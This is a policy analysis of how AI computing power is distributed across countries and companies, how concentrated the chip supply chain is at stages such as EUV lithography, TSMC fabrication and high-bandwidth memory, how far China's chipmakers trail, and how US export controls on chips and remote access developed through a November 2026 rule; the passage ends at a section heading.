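Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and estimates of domestic chip production to work out where chips end up. Of all AI compute added since 2022, 72% went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself. Epoch AI had estimated a similar split earlier, in May 2025, from a data set of known large clusters, with about three-quarters of their performance in the United States and 15% in China. Germany, Japan and France, which have long had powerful scientific supercomputers, had very little.

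China's share is the least certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that its figures for Chinese clusters are lower bounds, because they include only verified systems and China discloses little. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million, or 10% of the compute sold worldwide. The low and high estimates would put China's share at about 8% and 15%, far below the United States' share in either case.

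National shares can also be measured by data centers or by developers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 5,427 data centers in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, but most data centers do not train AI models. Poleg's chart of Epoch AI's model database shows that developers in the United States and China account for nearly all estimated frontier training compute. The chart groups compute by where developers are based, but an American company can train a model on chips in another country.

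### How many developers could train a frontier model

The number of capable developers depends on the threshold used. One possible test is whether a developer has enough chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, which takes about 29,000 H100s in the worked example. In Epoch AI's table of large data centers, 39 sites had more computing power than that by June 2026. The five hyperscalers owned 28 of them. SpaceXAI, Alibaba and three newer cloud companies (CoreWeave, Fluidstack and Nscale) owned seven, and the table lists no owner for the other four. The true number is higher because the table covers less than half of the world's AI compute.

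A company can have many chips without being a frontier developer. CoreWeave rents its chips out, and Microsoft and Amazon own far more compute than Anthropic uses but have less advanced models of their own. Another test is how far a developer's models trail the best ones. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that the best open-weight model, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the leading closed models on cybersecurity tasks in October 2026. Earlier in the year, the lag on a broader index was only about four months. If only the very best models count, there are perhaps three frontier developers. Counting developers that are half a year behind would add several of China's six leading AI companies, although all six together earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

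The number of capable developers can grow even as ownership of computing power becomes more concentrated. Suppose Amazon buys a million chips and rents them to ten start-ups. Amazon's share of ownership rises, and ten more companies can train large models. Better algorithms also let more companies train large models, but neither change guarantees more companies at the frontier.

### Why a few companies get so much

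Large clusters are expensive to build. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data center in Inner Mongolia with the computing power of 81,000 H100s and an estimated cost of $6.4 billion. At that price, about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, a site with the power of 29,000 H100s would cost $2.3 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic avoided this expense by renting, and reached the frontier without owning data centers. High capital costs therefore explain who owns the chips much better than who uses them.

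Data centers also take time to build, about 2.1 years for a gigawatt-scale site by Epoch AI's estimate. The computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, a company that started building a copy of today's largest site would finish when the largest was about twelve times as powerful. Announced projects suggest slower growth. Meta's planned Hyperion site would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, about two and a half times the current record. Either way, companies that secured land and power early have an advantage.

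Newer cloud companies show that this advantage has limits. CoreWeave's site in Denton, Texas, grew from 7,800 to 130,000 H100-equivalents in nine months. But much of the new companies' capacity goes to the same large customers, so they make ownership more diverse but do little to diversify use. Anthropic and G42 use Fluidstack's Lake Mariner site, and Microsoft uses Nscale's site in Portugal.

When chips are scarce, buyers who order early and in bulk get them. In *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips*, the think tank CNAS (2026) called chip production a binding constraint and warned that rising prices could exclude researchers. IFP, another think tank, reports that Nvidia expected orders worth $500 billion for 2025 and 2026. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion worth of a single generation of Nvidia's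 servers. Hyperscalers also pay less per chip than the average customer.

However, Nvidia has a reason to resist concentration, because a few very large buyers could demand lower prices or switch to their own chips. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel argues that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, finances new cloud companies for this reason. The growth in sales to smaller customers in early 2026 fits that account, although one quarter is little evidence.

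Revenue may be the most important factor in concentrating the use of compute. Patel put the cost of compute at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt and said that Anthropic had earned as much as $50 million per megawatt of the compute that serves customers. A company with that margin can outbid others for more compute. The $50 million figure is plausible given Anthropic's accounts. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, or about $51 million per megawatt if it had about 4 gigawatts at the time and used a third of that to serve customers.

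Renting can concentrate compute in the hands of the highest bidder as well as spread it around. SpaceXAI built Colossus 1 for its own models, then rented the entire site, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. The deal transferred the use of this compute from one frontier developer to another without changing who owned it.

This process also has a limit. Patel pointed out that anyone can rent a rack of current chips, run a free Chinese model on it and earn more than the rent. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to outbid everyone who does this, and he thought taking 70% of the world's compute by 2028 would require paying $25 million to $50 million per megawatt. He added that both companies are holding back their strongest models for safety reasons, which reduces what they can earn and therefore what they can bid.

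State-backed projects could be an exception, because governments do not need to earn the money back. Ahmed and Wahed had called for a "national research cloud" for universities. The US Department of Energy came closer to that in 2025, when it announced Solstice, a system of 100,000 Nvidia GPUs designed with Oracle for Argonne National Laboratory (CSET, 2025). That is more than three times as many chips as in the worked example. Solstice could matter a great deal to scientists, though it is small compared with OpenAI's computing power. G42's site in the Emirates, by contrast, will provide a frontier developer with up to 2 million H100-equivalents by 2028 if it is built as planned.

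The policy inference from 2024 was that a handful of cloud providers could report on most large users of computing power. Such reporting still works well for OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all of theirs, but the list of providers must now include Oracle, CoreWeave and SpaceX as well as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Reports about cloud customers don't cover Google, Meta or SpaceXAI when they train models on their own chips, so those companies would have to report on themselves.

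### A small share can still be a lot of compute

Owners other than the five hyperscalers had 29% of AI compute at the end of 2025, a smaller share than in early 2024 but a far larger amount. The table is based on the assumption that the world total tripled each year over the period, as Epoch AI estimates it did in 2025.

| | Early 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| World AI compute (H100-equivalents) | 2.9 million | 20 million |
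| Share outside the five hyperscalers | 37% | 29% |
| Amount outside the five hyperscalers | 1.1 million | 5.8 million |
| The same amount in clusters of 29,000 | 37 | 200 |

The five companies' share of the world's compute rose, but everyone else's compute still grew more than fivefold. If the world total tripled again in 2026, everyone else's compute would have kept growing unless the five companies raised their share from 71% to about 90% that year.

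Two hundred is an upper limit on how many runs of 10^26 FLOP the remainder could have supported at once, because many of these chips are in small clusters or busy serving customers. But a single run needs only one suitable cluster. The largest known data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and the 29,000 needed for one run are about 2% of that. Huawei's Horinger site has about 5% as much computing power as Colossus 2, but it could finish the same run in about 36 days if its chips trained as efficiently as H100s.

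The amount of compute outside the five hyperscalers matters most for a rule meant to keep a particular dangerous capability out of reach, because the rule has to cover everyone with enough chips for that capability. This compute grew about 2.6-fold a year in the table, and Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls about sixfold a year. At these rates, the number of training runs it could support at that capability grows about sixteenfold a year, even while the hyperscalers' share rises.

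## Few suppliers at the key stages of chipmaking

Almost all advanced AI chips pass through the same few factories, whoever ends up owning them. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates nearly all of them, including competing designs. It relies on lithography machines from one Dutch company and on memory from three manufacturers, two in South Korea and one in the United States. Early AI governance researchers thought that having so few suppliers would let governments control the supply of compute at its source.

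In 2018, Hwang described chip design and fabrication as concentrated in a few companies. TSMC's nearest competitors in 2016 were GlobalFoundries with 11% of the contract chipmaking market, UMC with 9% and SMIC, a Chinese company, with 6%. Saif Khan of CSET then examined the rest of the supply chain. He and Alexander Mann argued in 2020 that the United States and a few allied democracies controlled the supply chains for the best AI chips and could therefore use export controls. In 2021, Khan singled out manufacturing equipment, above all lithography machines. Sastry and colleagues relied on the same supply chain structure in 2024 but added that it could change. They also wrote that some experts thought older lithography machines could make high-end chips, though significantly less efficiently.

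### When a concentrated market is a chokepoint

Economists often measure market concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated under US merger guidelines. In mid-2026, the three largest contract chipmakers alone gave their market a score of about 5,300. Nvidia's share of the world's AI compute gives a score of at least 4,350. Chip design and chip fabrication are similarly concentrated by this measure, but it doesn't account for how much more easily a buyer can replace Nvidia than TSMC.

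A stage with few suppliers is a chokepoint only if substitutes are slow to arrive and somebody can stop sales. A substitute need not be as good as the original, since a buyer may be able to make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Stopping sales usually falls to governments, because companies want to sell. The suppliers' locations therefore matter, since one government can restrict three companies in its own country but needs another government's agreement if one of them is elsewhere.

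Even a complete ban works slowly if buyers have prepared for it. According to Epoch AI, Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before US controls took effect in December 2024. That was enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend AI chips, and Epoch AI expected it to last until some time in 2026.

A chokepoint also differs from a bottleneck, which is whatever currently limits total production. A bottleneck can disappear within a year or two if suppliers expand.

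### From blueprint to finished chip

Engineers at companies such as Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips by laying out billions of transistors, the tiny switches that carry out the arithmetic. They then send the design to a manufacturer. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, chips designed by Nvidia provided over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025.

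The manufacturer transfers the design to a silicon wafer by lithography. A machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, and chemical treatment then turns the pattern into structures in the material beneath. The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be:

finest line ≈ k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and k, for which 0.3 is a realistic value, reflects the quality of the process. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometers with an aperture of up to 1.35, which gives lines of about 43 nanometers. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometers with an aperture of 0.33, which gives lines of about 12 nanometers. A factory can make finer patterns with a DUV machine by building up one layer in several passes, a method called multipatterning.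 DUV can therefore substitute for EUV, but each extra pass takes time and adds another chance of error.

Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines. They are the clearest chokepoint in the chain because one government has direct authority over the sole supplier, and the machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

Chipmakers build up dozens of layers on a chip by repeating lithography, etching and other steps. The industry names each generation of the process in nanometers, such as 7 or 5. A smaller number means a more advanced process, though it no longer corresponds to the size of any feature. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has 85% to 95% of the world's capacity at 5 nanometers and below, the range that leading AI chips use.

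TSMC's share at 5 nanometers and below is the relevant one for AI. Other measures of its share cover broader markets. TSMC had 72.5% of all contract chipmaking, from AI processors to simple power chips, in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and SMIC had 5.4% in the same quarter, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, expected that in 2026 TSMC would have 44% of a broader market that includes companies manufacturing their own chips.

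TSMC faces new competition at the leading edge. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both brought 2-nanometer chips to market in the first quarter of 2026, while TSMC's first was not due until the third. But these chips were a laptop processor and a phone processor, and Counterpoint Research reports that Samsung was still working mainly on its yield, the share of chips that are usable. TSMC's customers do not seem to have gained much leverage. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC had record third-quarter earnings and had become more explicit about its bargaining power.

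If Intel or Samsung succeeds, Nvidia and Google will have an alternative to TSMC, perhaps within a few years. China will not gain one, because both companies use ASML's EUV machines and are based in the United States or South Korea. So fabrication could become less concentrated and still be a chokepoint for China.

The finished piece of silicon, called a logic die, needs fast memory beside it. This high-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory dies connected by thousands of fine wires. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of it. Epoch AI estimates that HBM rose from 52% to 63% of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025, while logic dies made up about 13% to 14%.

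In the last stage, packaging, TSMC mounts the logic dies and the memory side by side on a base that connects them. Virtually all high-end AI chips use its method, CoWoS. TSMC had the capacity to process 13,000 to 16,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2023, and Epoch AI estimates 90,000 to 110,000 for the end of 2026, about seven times as many. This growth indicates that packaging is easier to expand than EUV lithography.

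Packaging and memory were the bottlenecks for AI chips in 2025. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that year, but only about 12% of advanced logic production. They could get more logic wafers by outbidding the makers of phone and computer chips, but there were few other buyers of CoWoS or HBM to outbid. By the second quarter of 2026 advanced logic was scarce too, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026).

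### New designers, same factories

Concentration has proved least durable in chip design. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped Google about 800,000 TPUs, the company's own AI chips, in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter, and that these were equivalent to 2 million H100s. Nvidia is expected to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, an average of 5.75 million a quarter. Measured in H100-equivalents, Google's volume was therefore about a third of Nvidia's, or somewhat less if Nvidia's output was above its average by then.

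The chips also seem to be competitive in quality. Broadcom's chief executive said the new TPU 8i matches or surpasses Nvidia's Vera Rubin, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. He has an interest in saying so, but customers' orders also suggest the chips are competitive. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that Google had begun to sell TPUs to other companies and that Anthropic wanted at least a million. Broadcom has also started shipping OpenAI's first chip.

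Nvidia's share has fairly clearly fallen since the 2024 paper, but comparing that paper's figure of over 90% with the newer figure of about 66% overstates the drop. The older figure covered only data center GPUs, while the newer one covers all AI compute, including Google's and Amazon's chips.

Designers can enter the market because they do not need a factory and can buy much of the expertise. Google works with Broadcom, and Amazon with Marvell and Alchip. Nvidia's main protection is CUDA, the software that most AI developers use to program its chips. A company that buys a million chips can afford to rewrite its programs for different hardware, but a small customer usually cannot. Money does not guarantee success. Epoch AI notes that Meta and Microsoft also have chip programs but produce far fewer chips than Google and Amazon.

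All of these competitors depend on the same suppliers. Each TPU that Broadcom ships uses high-bandwidth memory, logic from TSMC, and packaging capacity that Nvidia also wants. More competition in chip design therefore changes who gets these scarce inputs but does not create alternatives to the companies that make them.

Like Google, Huawei designs its own AI chips, but it has much less access to TSMC and to foreign memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2026 output to be 880,000 H100-equivalents. At the third-quarter rate, Broadcom ships that much for Google in less than six weeks. Google started from a stronger position in AI, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of access to suppliers, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to design skill.

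A rule that applied only to Nvidia would now miss perhaps a third of the world's AI compute. Extending it to all American chip designers would miss much less, since Google, Amazon, AMD and Broadcom are also American. A rule that applied to TSMC or the memory makers would reach all of these companies.

### How far China has come

China's progress is the best evidence against the premise. Its largest contract chipmaker, SMIC, increased its revenue by 20% in the second quarter of 2026 and had nearly caught up with Samsung in market share. That revenue includes many older kinds of chips, so the density of SMIC's best process is a better measure of its progress. The process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter without EUV machines, so Sastry and colleagues' footnote about older machines was right.

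TSMC's N3P process, which Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips, fits 224 million transistors per square millimeter. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to reach 137 million for Huawei's chips in late 2028, by which time TSMC should have a denser process and have kept its twofold lead. It does not expect SMIC to get past the equivalent of 5 nanometers this decade, because Chinese EUV machines probably won't arrive until after 2030. TSMC began volume production at 5 nanometers in 2020, so SMIC would be about eight years behind in 2028.

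Density is only part of SMIC's problem, since a factory also has to make chips without defects. If defects fall at random over a wafer, the share of good dies is approximately

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimeter and A is the area of the die. Huawei's main chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two logic dies of about 665 square millimeters, and a teardown found that TSMC had made them. The newer Ascend 950 depends much more on SMIC and has two dies of only about 400 square millimeters. Suppose that D is 0.3. The yield is then 14% for the larger die and 30% for the smaller one, so a wafer of small dies gives more than twice as much usable silicon. Epoch AI thinks this is the likely reason for the change. The price is a chip with less room for circuits.

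The table compares the two companies' estimated output for 2026.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| Total H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, each with less than a sixth of the computing power, so it produces less than 4% as much compute. The share reaches 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals. The Council on Foreign Relations argued that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with these figures, since a 26-fold increase would match Nvidia's 2026 output. The claim is closer to the truth if it counts only the few Huawei chips that use Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

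Memory is currently Huawei's main constraint. Epoch AI estimates that of Huawei's 1.5 million chips, about 430,000 use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that the company stockpiled or smuggled earlier, 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM, and only 240,000 use HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC. The other 750,000 use slower memory, which works well for reading a user's prompt but less well for generating the answer.

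Epoch AI projects that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. That projection excludes chips with slower memory, which Huawei can probably make entirely from Chinese parts. Including them gives a fairer measure of what China can produce by itself, though the total is still very small. Counting each as half an H100, the 990,000 chips with Chinese memory of either kind come to roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2% of Nvidia's output in 2026.

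The memory shortage should ease. CXMT devoted 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI divides the gap between the two companies, counting only Chinese HBM for Huawei, into two factors:

gap in compute = gap in usable HBM × gap in compute per gigabyte of HBM

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

China closes most of the memory gap within two years, but the total gap only halves because Nvidia's chips get more performance from each gigabyte. The constraint is then once again the quality of the logic, where the lack of EUV machines matters most.

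Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Its output would have to roughly double each year from 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the total computing power of AI chips sold has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so Huawei's share would shrink if that pace continued. But in 2030 it would still produce more than half as much compute as Nvidia does in 2026. That would defeat a policy meant to keep China below a fixed amount of compute, but not necessarily one meant to preserve a lead.

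### What a smaller supply can still do

A country with few chips can concentrate them. *How AI Chips Are Made*, published by the research group IAPS, cites an estimate that 40% of the growth in training compute comes from using more chips, about 27% from using better ones, and the rest from longer training runs. Huawei has therefore put much of its effort into connecting large numbers of weak chips. Its next system links 8,192 of them, compared with 72 in Nvidia's current racks. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because any chip in Nvidia's rack can reach any other at full speed, while data in Huawei's system may have to cross several shared and congested links.

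Software has also held Chinese chips back. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the next few years.

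This weakness may be temporary. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. The delivery company Meituan has claimed that it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible. If each accelerator does half the work of an H100, the cluster is equivalent to 25,000 H100s. At the H100 utilization assumed in the worked example, it could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 116 days. Control of the supply chain can therefore limit how many large projects China runs at once without preventing any single one.

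Huawei's Horinger data center shows the scale of what China has built. Epoch AI estimates that it has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center. The 81,000 H100-equivalents running at Horinger since August are only about 5% of Colossus 2's capacity, so the estimate probably includes a building due to open in late December, which would bring the site to 104,000. Epoch AI puts the site's power for computing equipment at 170 megawatts in August, or about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, around half of what OpenAI's mix of chips delivers.

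Horinger is also weaker evidence of independence than it seems. Epoch AI believes it uses Ascend 910B and 910C chips, and the 910C in the teardown contained Korean memory and TSMC logic dies. Epoch AI expects the next building, which should open in early 2028, to be the first to use the Ascend 950.

### How the early claims fared

| Stage | Leading suppliers | How far behind China is | Result for the early claim |
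|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, with over 66% of AI compute at the end of 2025, then Google, Amazon and AMD | Three to four years in chip performance, partly because of manufacturing | Weakened: large buyers have alternatives to Nvidia |
| EUV lithography | ASML, the only maker | No machines of its own until after 2030 | Held |
| Fabrication | TSMC, with 85–95% of capacity at 5 nanometers and below | Half the density, and about eight years by 2028 | Held against China, though Intel and Samsung may give others a choice |
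| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Two generations in quality, with volume growing quickly | A chokepoint that early work largely overlooked, and one that is likely to weaken by 2030 |
| Packaging | TSMC, for virtually all high-end AI chips | Able to package current chips, unproven with larger ones | More a bottleneck than a chokepoint |

In their account of concentration, Sastry and colleagues focused on design, lithography and fabrication and mentioned high-bandwidth memory only in passing. But two years later, it was the main limit on Huawei's output. A list of chokepoints needs regular review because a change in how engineers build chips can create a new chokepoint as well as remove an old one.

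Packaging is rated low because of Huawei's own plans. The company intends to quadruple the performance of its chips between the Ascend 950 and the 970, although SMIC's process will improve density by only about 20%. Most of the gain has to come from making larger dies and putting more of them in each package. Huawei may fail because one bad component can ruin an expensive package, but no foreign company can block the attempt.

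### Why the structure lasted

Chipmaking depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing the work and cannot fully write down. A rival can gain some of this knowledge by hiring the people who have it. Hwang recounts that SMIC recruited two of TSMC's research leaders, Shang-Yi Chiang and Liang Mong-song, and that TSMC's chairman complained of talent that "only departs and never arrives". The recruits may well have contributed to SMIC's progress. But eight years after Hwang's account, SMIC's transistor density is still half of TSMC's, because much of the knowledge is spread across large teams and their suppliers.

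Those suppliers depend on one another, so it is hard to copy one without copying the others. ASML buys the mirrors for its EUV machines from Zeiss and the lasers from Trumpf, both German companies with few or no rivals in these products. A Chinese competitor would have to match all of these companies, and chipmakers would then have to learn to use its machines.

The cost of each new generation has also driven companies out. GlobalFoundries, second in Hwang's ranking, gave up its 7-nanometer process in 2018. The remaining companies need enormous sales to pay for the next generation. Based on market shares for the second quarter of 2026, TSMC takes in about 13 times as much revenue as SMIC, so it can spend far more on research and factories, even though SMIC has the support of the Chinese state. TSMC's share of contract chipmaking has grown during the AI boom, from 69% at the end of 2024 to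 73% in early 2026, according to Counterpoint Research.

TSMC's high production volume gives it experience as well as money. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC finished about 3.4 million wafers on its 3- and 5-nanometer processes in 2025. Engineers find the causes of defects by studying finished wafers, and no other company has nearly as many advanced ones to study. *The Closing Window* adds that new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature, and that a simpler way to make AI chips is unlikely to appear soon.

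These advantages protect the memory makers less. CXMT already mass-produces ordinary memory, and HBM is a stack of similar dies, so it mainly has to improve its dies and learn to stack them. SMIC, by contrast, has to reach the next generation without the machine that every other leading chipmaker uses.

### Do controls speed up the search for substitutes?

Hwang warned that a policy exploiting dependence on scarce hardware may help end that dependence. The warning applies directly to chokepoints, and Sastry and colleagues listed "decoupling" among the risks of controlling compute. Since the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Huawei has gained customers that would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, and Chinese chipmakers have had a strong reason to replace foreign parts.

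The usual reply is that China was already trying to build its own chip industry. In 2014 its government published a plan to lead the whole semiconductor supply chain by 2030, backed by $100 billion to $150 billion in public and private money. A state-owned investor led a $100 million investment in the AI chip start-up Cambricon in 2017, and the industry ministry set performance targets for Chinese training chips. The United States had restricted some exports by then, including processors for sites connected with a Chinese supercomputer in 2015, but China published its plan before those restrictions.

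This history shows that the controls did not create China's wish for independence, but they may still have affected how hard China tried and how fast it succeeded. A government can subsidize a chip company for years without persuading anyone to use its products, and the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers. Chinese developers who must work with Ascend chips find the faults in Huawei's software, and each repair makes the chips more attractive to the next user.

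The objection is stronger against controls on chips than against controls on equipment. A ban on finished chips gives Chinese manufacturers a protected market. A ban on EUV machines also encourages Chinese firms to develop their own, but in the meantime it deprives SMIC of the equipment it would use to serve that market.

In 2026 the extra demand could raise Huawei's output only a little, because Huawei was short of memory and had to compete for it with other Chinese chip designers. The demand did help pay for new capacity at CXMT and SMIC. Once CXMT produces enough HBM, perhaps between 2028 and 2030, Huawei will be able to make more chips when demand rises, so a ban on finished chips will help it more than it does now. Controls on EUV lithography will then have to be the main limit on Chinese chip production.

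## Whether chips can be withheld from chosen users

Controls on lithography machines limit how many chips China can make. Since 2022 the United States has also tried to limit how many chips Chinese companies can buy, and in November 2026 it extended the effort to chips they rent abroad. These controls all depend on computing power being excludable, meaning someone can stop a particular user from getting it.

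That can mean any of three things:

- the physical claim: whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it
- the political claim: governments that can deny chips to a rival will keep doing so
- the strategic claim: a rival without the chips stays behind

Early researchers argued that it is physically possible to withhold chips from chosen users. For an export control to achieve much, the government must also keep it in place long enough, and the rival must do worse without the chips.

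### What possession of a chip allows

Sastry and colleagues concluded that compute can be withheld from particular people or particular uses. They reasoned that people who use an AI chip either have it themselves or rent time on it from a cloud company. A renter's instructions reach the chip through a network connection, and whoever has the chip controls that connection. The holder can therefore turn a customer away, cut one off, or expel a hacker after noticing the intrusion.

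The argument is sound, but the power to exclude users belongs to whoever holds the chip, who is rarely a government. A US agency cannot turn off a server in Malaysia. It can threaten the server's owner with penalties or refuse to license the next shipment, but to do either it has to know who the owner's customers are. Once a smuggled server is running in China, its owner can deny access to American officials as easily as to any other user.

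Sastry and colleagues reported serious doubts about whether the United States was targeting and enforcing its controls well, and listed evasion among the risks. Some critics they cited thought Washington had acted too early and should have kept China dependent on supply chains that democracies dominate. Sastry and colleagues did not claim that withholding chips would work as a policy, but the American rules depended from the start on more than the physical ability to withhold them.

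### The rules of 2022 and 2023

On October 7, 2022, the United States banned the sale of the most AI-relevant chips to Chinese organizations. It also restricted the equipment and software China would need to make its own. The rules did not cover consumer products such as gaming chips. The restrictions could work only if Chinese developers needed the best data-center chips, had to own them, and could not get them elsewhere.

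The first problem was the definition of a restricted chip. The rules covered a chip only if it exceeded one limit on computing speed and another on the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections of the H100 and sold the result to China as the H800. The revision of October 17, 2023 dropped the connection test, which brought the H800 under the ban, but it did not affect the chips Nvidia had already delivered. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s and released it in December 2024.

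The other problem was that the rules restricted shipments but not rentals. A Chinese company could legally rent the same chips in a data center in Southeast Asia, as long as neither the owner of the chips nor its parent company had its headquarters in China. By 2023 several researchers had published proposals to close this gap with identity checks on cloud customers. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 included a requirement to report foreign customers who rented enough compute for a very large training run, but it did not block the rentals, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The gap stayed open until November 2026.

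### The AI Diffusion Rule and the return of legal sales

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, also known as the AI Diffusion Framework, in its last days in January 2025. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as a worldwide licensing system that would have sorted countries into tiers, with new controls on the weights of certain models. The rule would have made sense if chips reached China mainly through third countries and those countries would accept American limits on what they could buy.

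In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and would write a replacement. It never fully worked out the replacement, and it formally rescinded most of the old rule only in November 2026. The worldwide licensing system was never tried, so nobody learned whether it could keep chips from China.

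US policy on direct chip sales to China changed three times in 2025. Nvidia had designed a weaker chip for China, the H20, after the 2023 revision of the export controls. The US government began to require a license for it in April 2025 and said in July that it would grant the licenses. In December it allowed sales of the H200, which has about the same computing speed as the H100 and more memory.

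Few H200s seem to have reached mainland China. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that about 40,000 arrived in the eleven months after the decision. That is around 2% of the roughly 2 million H100-equivalents in China at the end of 2025, though 40,000 chips in one cluster could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 73 days. American licensing may not be the main reason so few arrived. Beijing has tried to forgo US chips to push its companies toward domestic ones, according to *Recursive Self-Denial*, a study by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy.

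The licenses Washington did grant raise doubts about how carefully it checked buyers. Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, reports that the Commerce Department approved H200 sales to a company whose Beijing office appeared vacant. The company's owners had links to a fund already on the department's trade blacklist.

### The rule of November 2026

In the summer of 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model close to the frontier. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that a US agency had begun to map how Chinese companies legally rent Nvidia chips overseas. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on November 19. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to bring remote access into line with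 the existing controls on physical shipments.

Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a license if they know that the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to Chinese companies. The rule also covers companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo, and it looks through subsidiaries to the ultimate parent. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it works with:

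TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100 has a TPP of 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s.

By the arithmetic of the worked example, 760 H100s would need more than ten years for a run of 10^26 FLOP. The rule therefore prevents developers from renting chips for the largest runs. The same chips could repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 in about four months, so the rule still allows runs that were impressive two years ago. Data centers that share work over a network count as one, so a developer can't split a large run between them. Unconnected sites that each stay below the threshold could still run separate experiments or answer users' questions.

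The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on. Shipments to qualifying companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, but the shipper must report them.

Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". The United States does not hold these chips, but it can decide whether their owners get more. That is a serious threat to a data-center company that plans to keep growing, but hardly one to a shell company that plans to buy once and disappear.

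There is little to observe yet because that deadline is still more than two months away. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) links to a report that data centers in Asia were already sounding out American customers to replace Chinese ones, which suggests at least some owners expect to comply.

### How many chips got through

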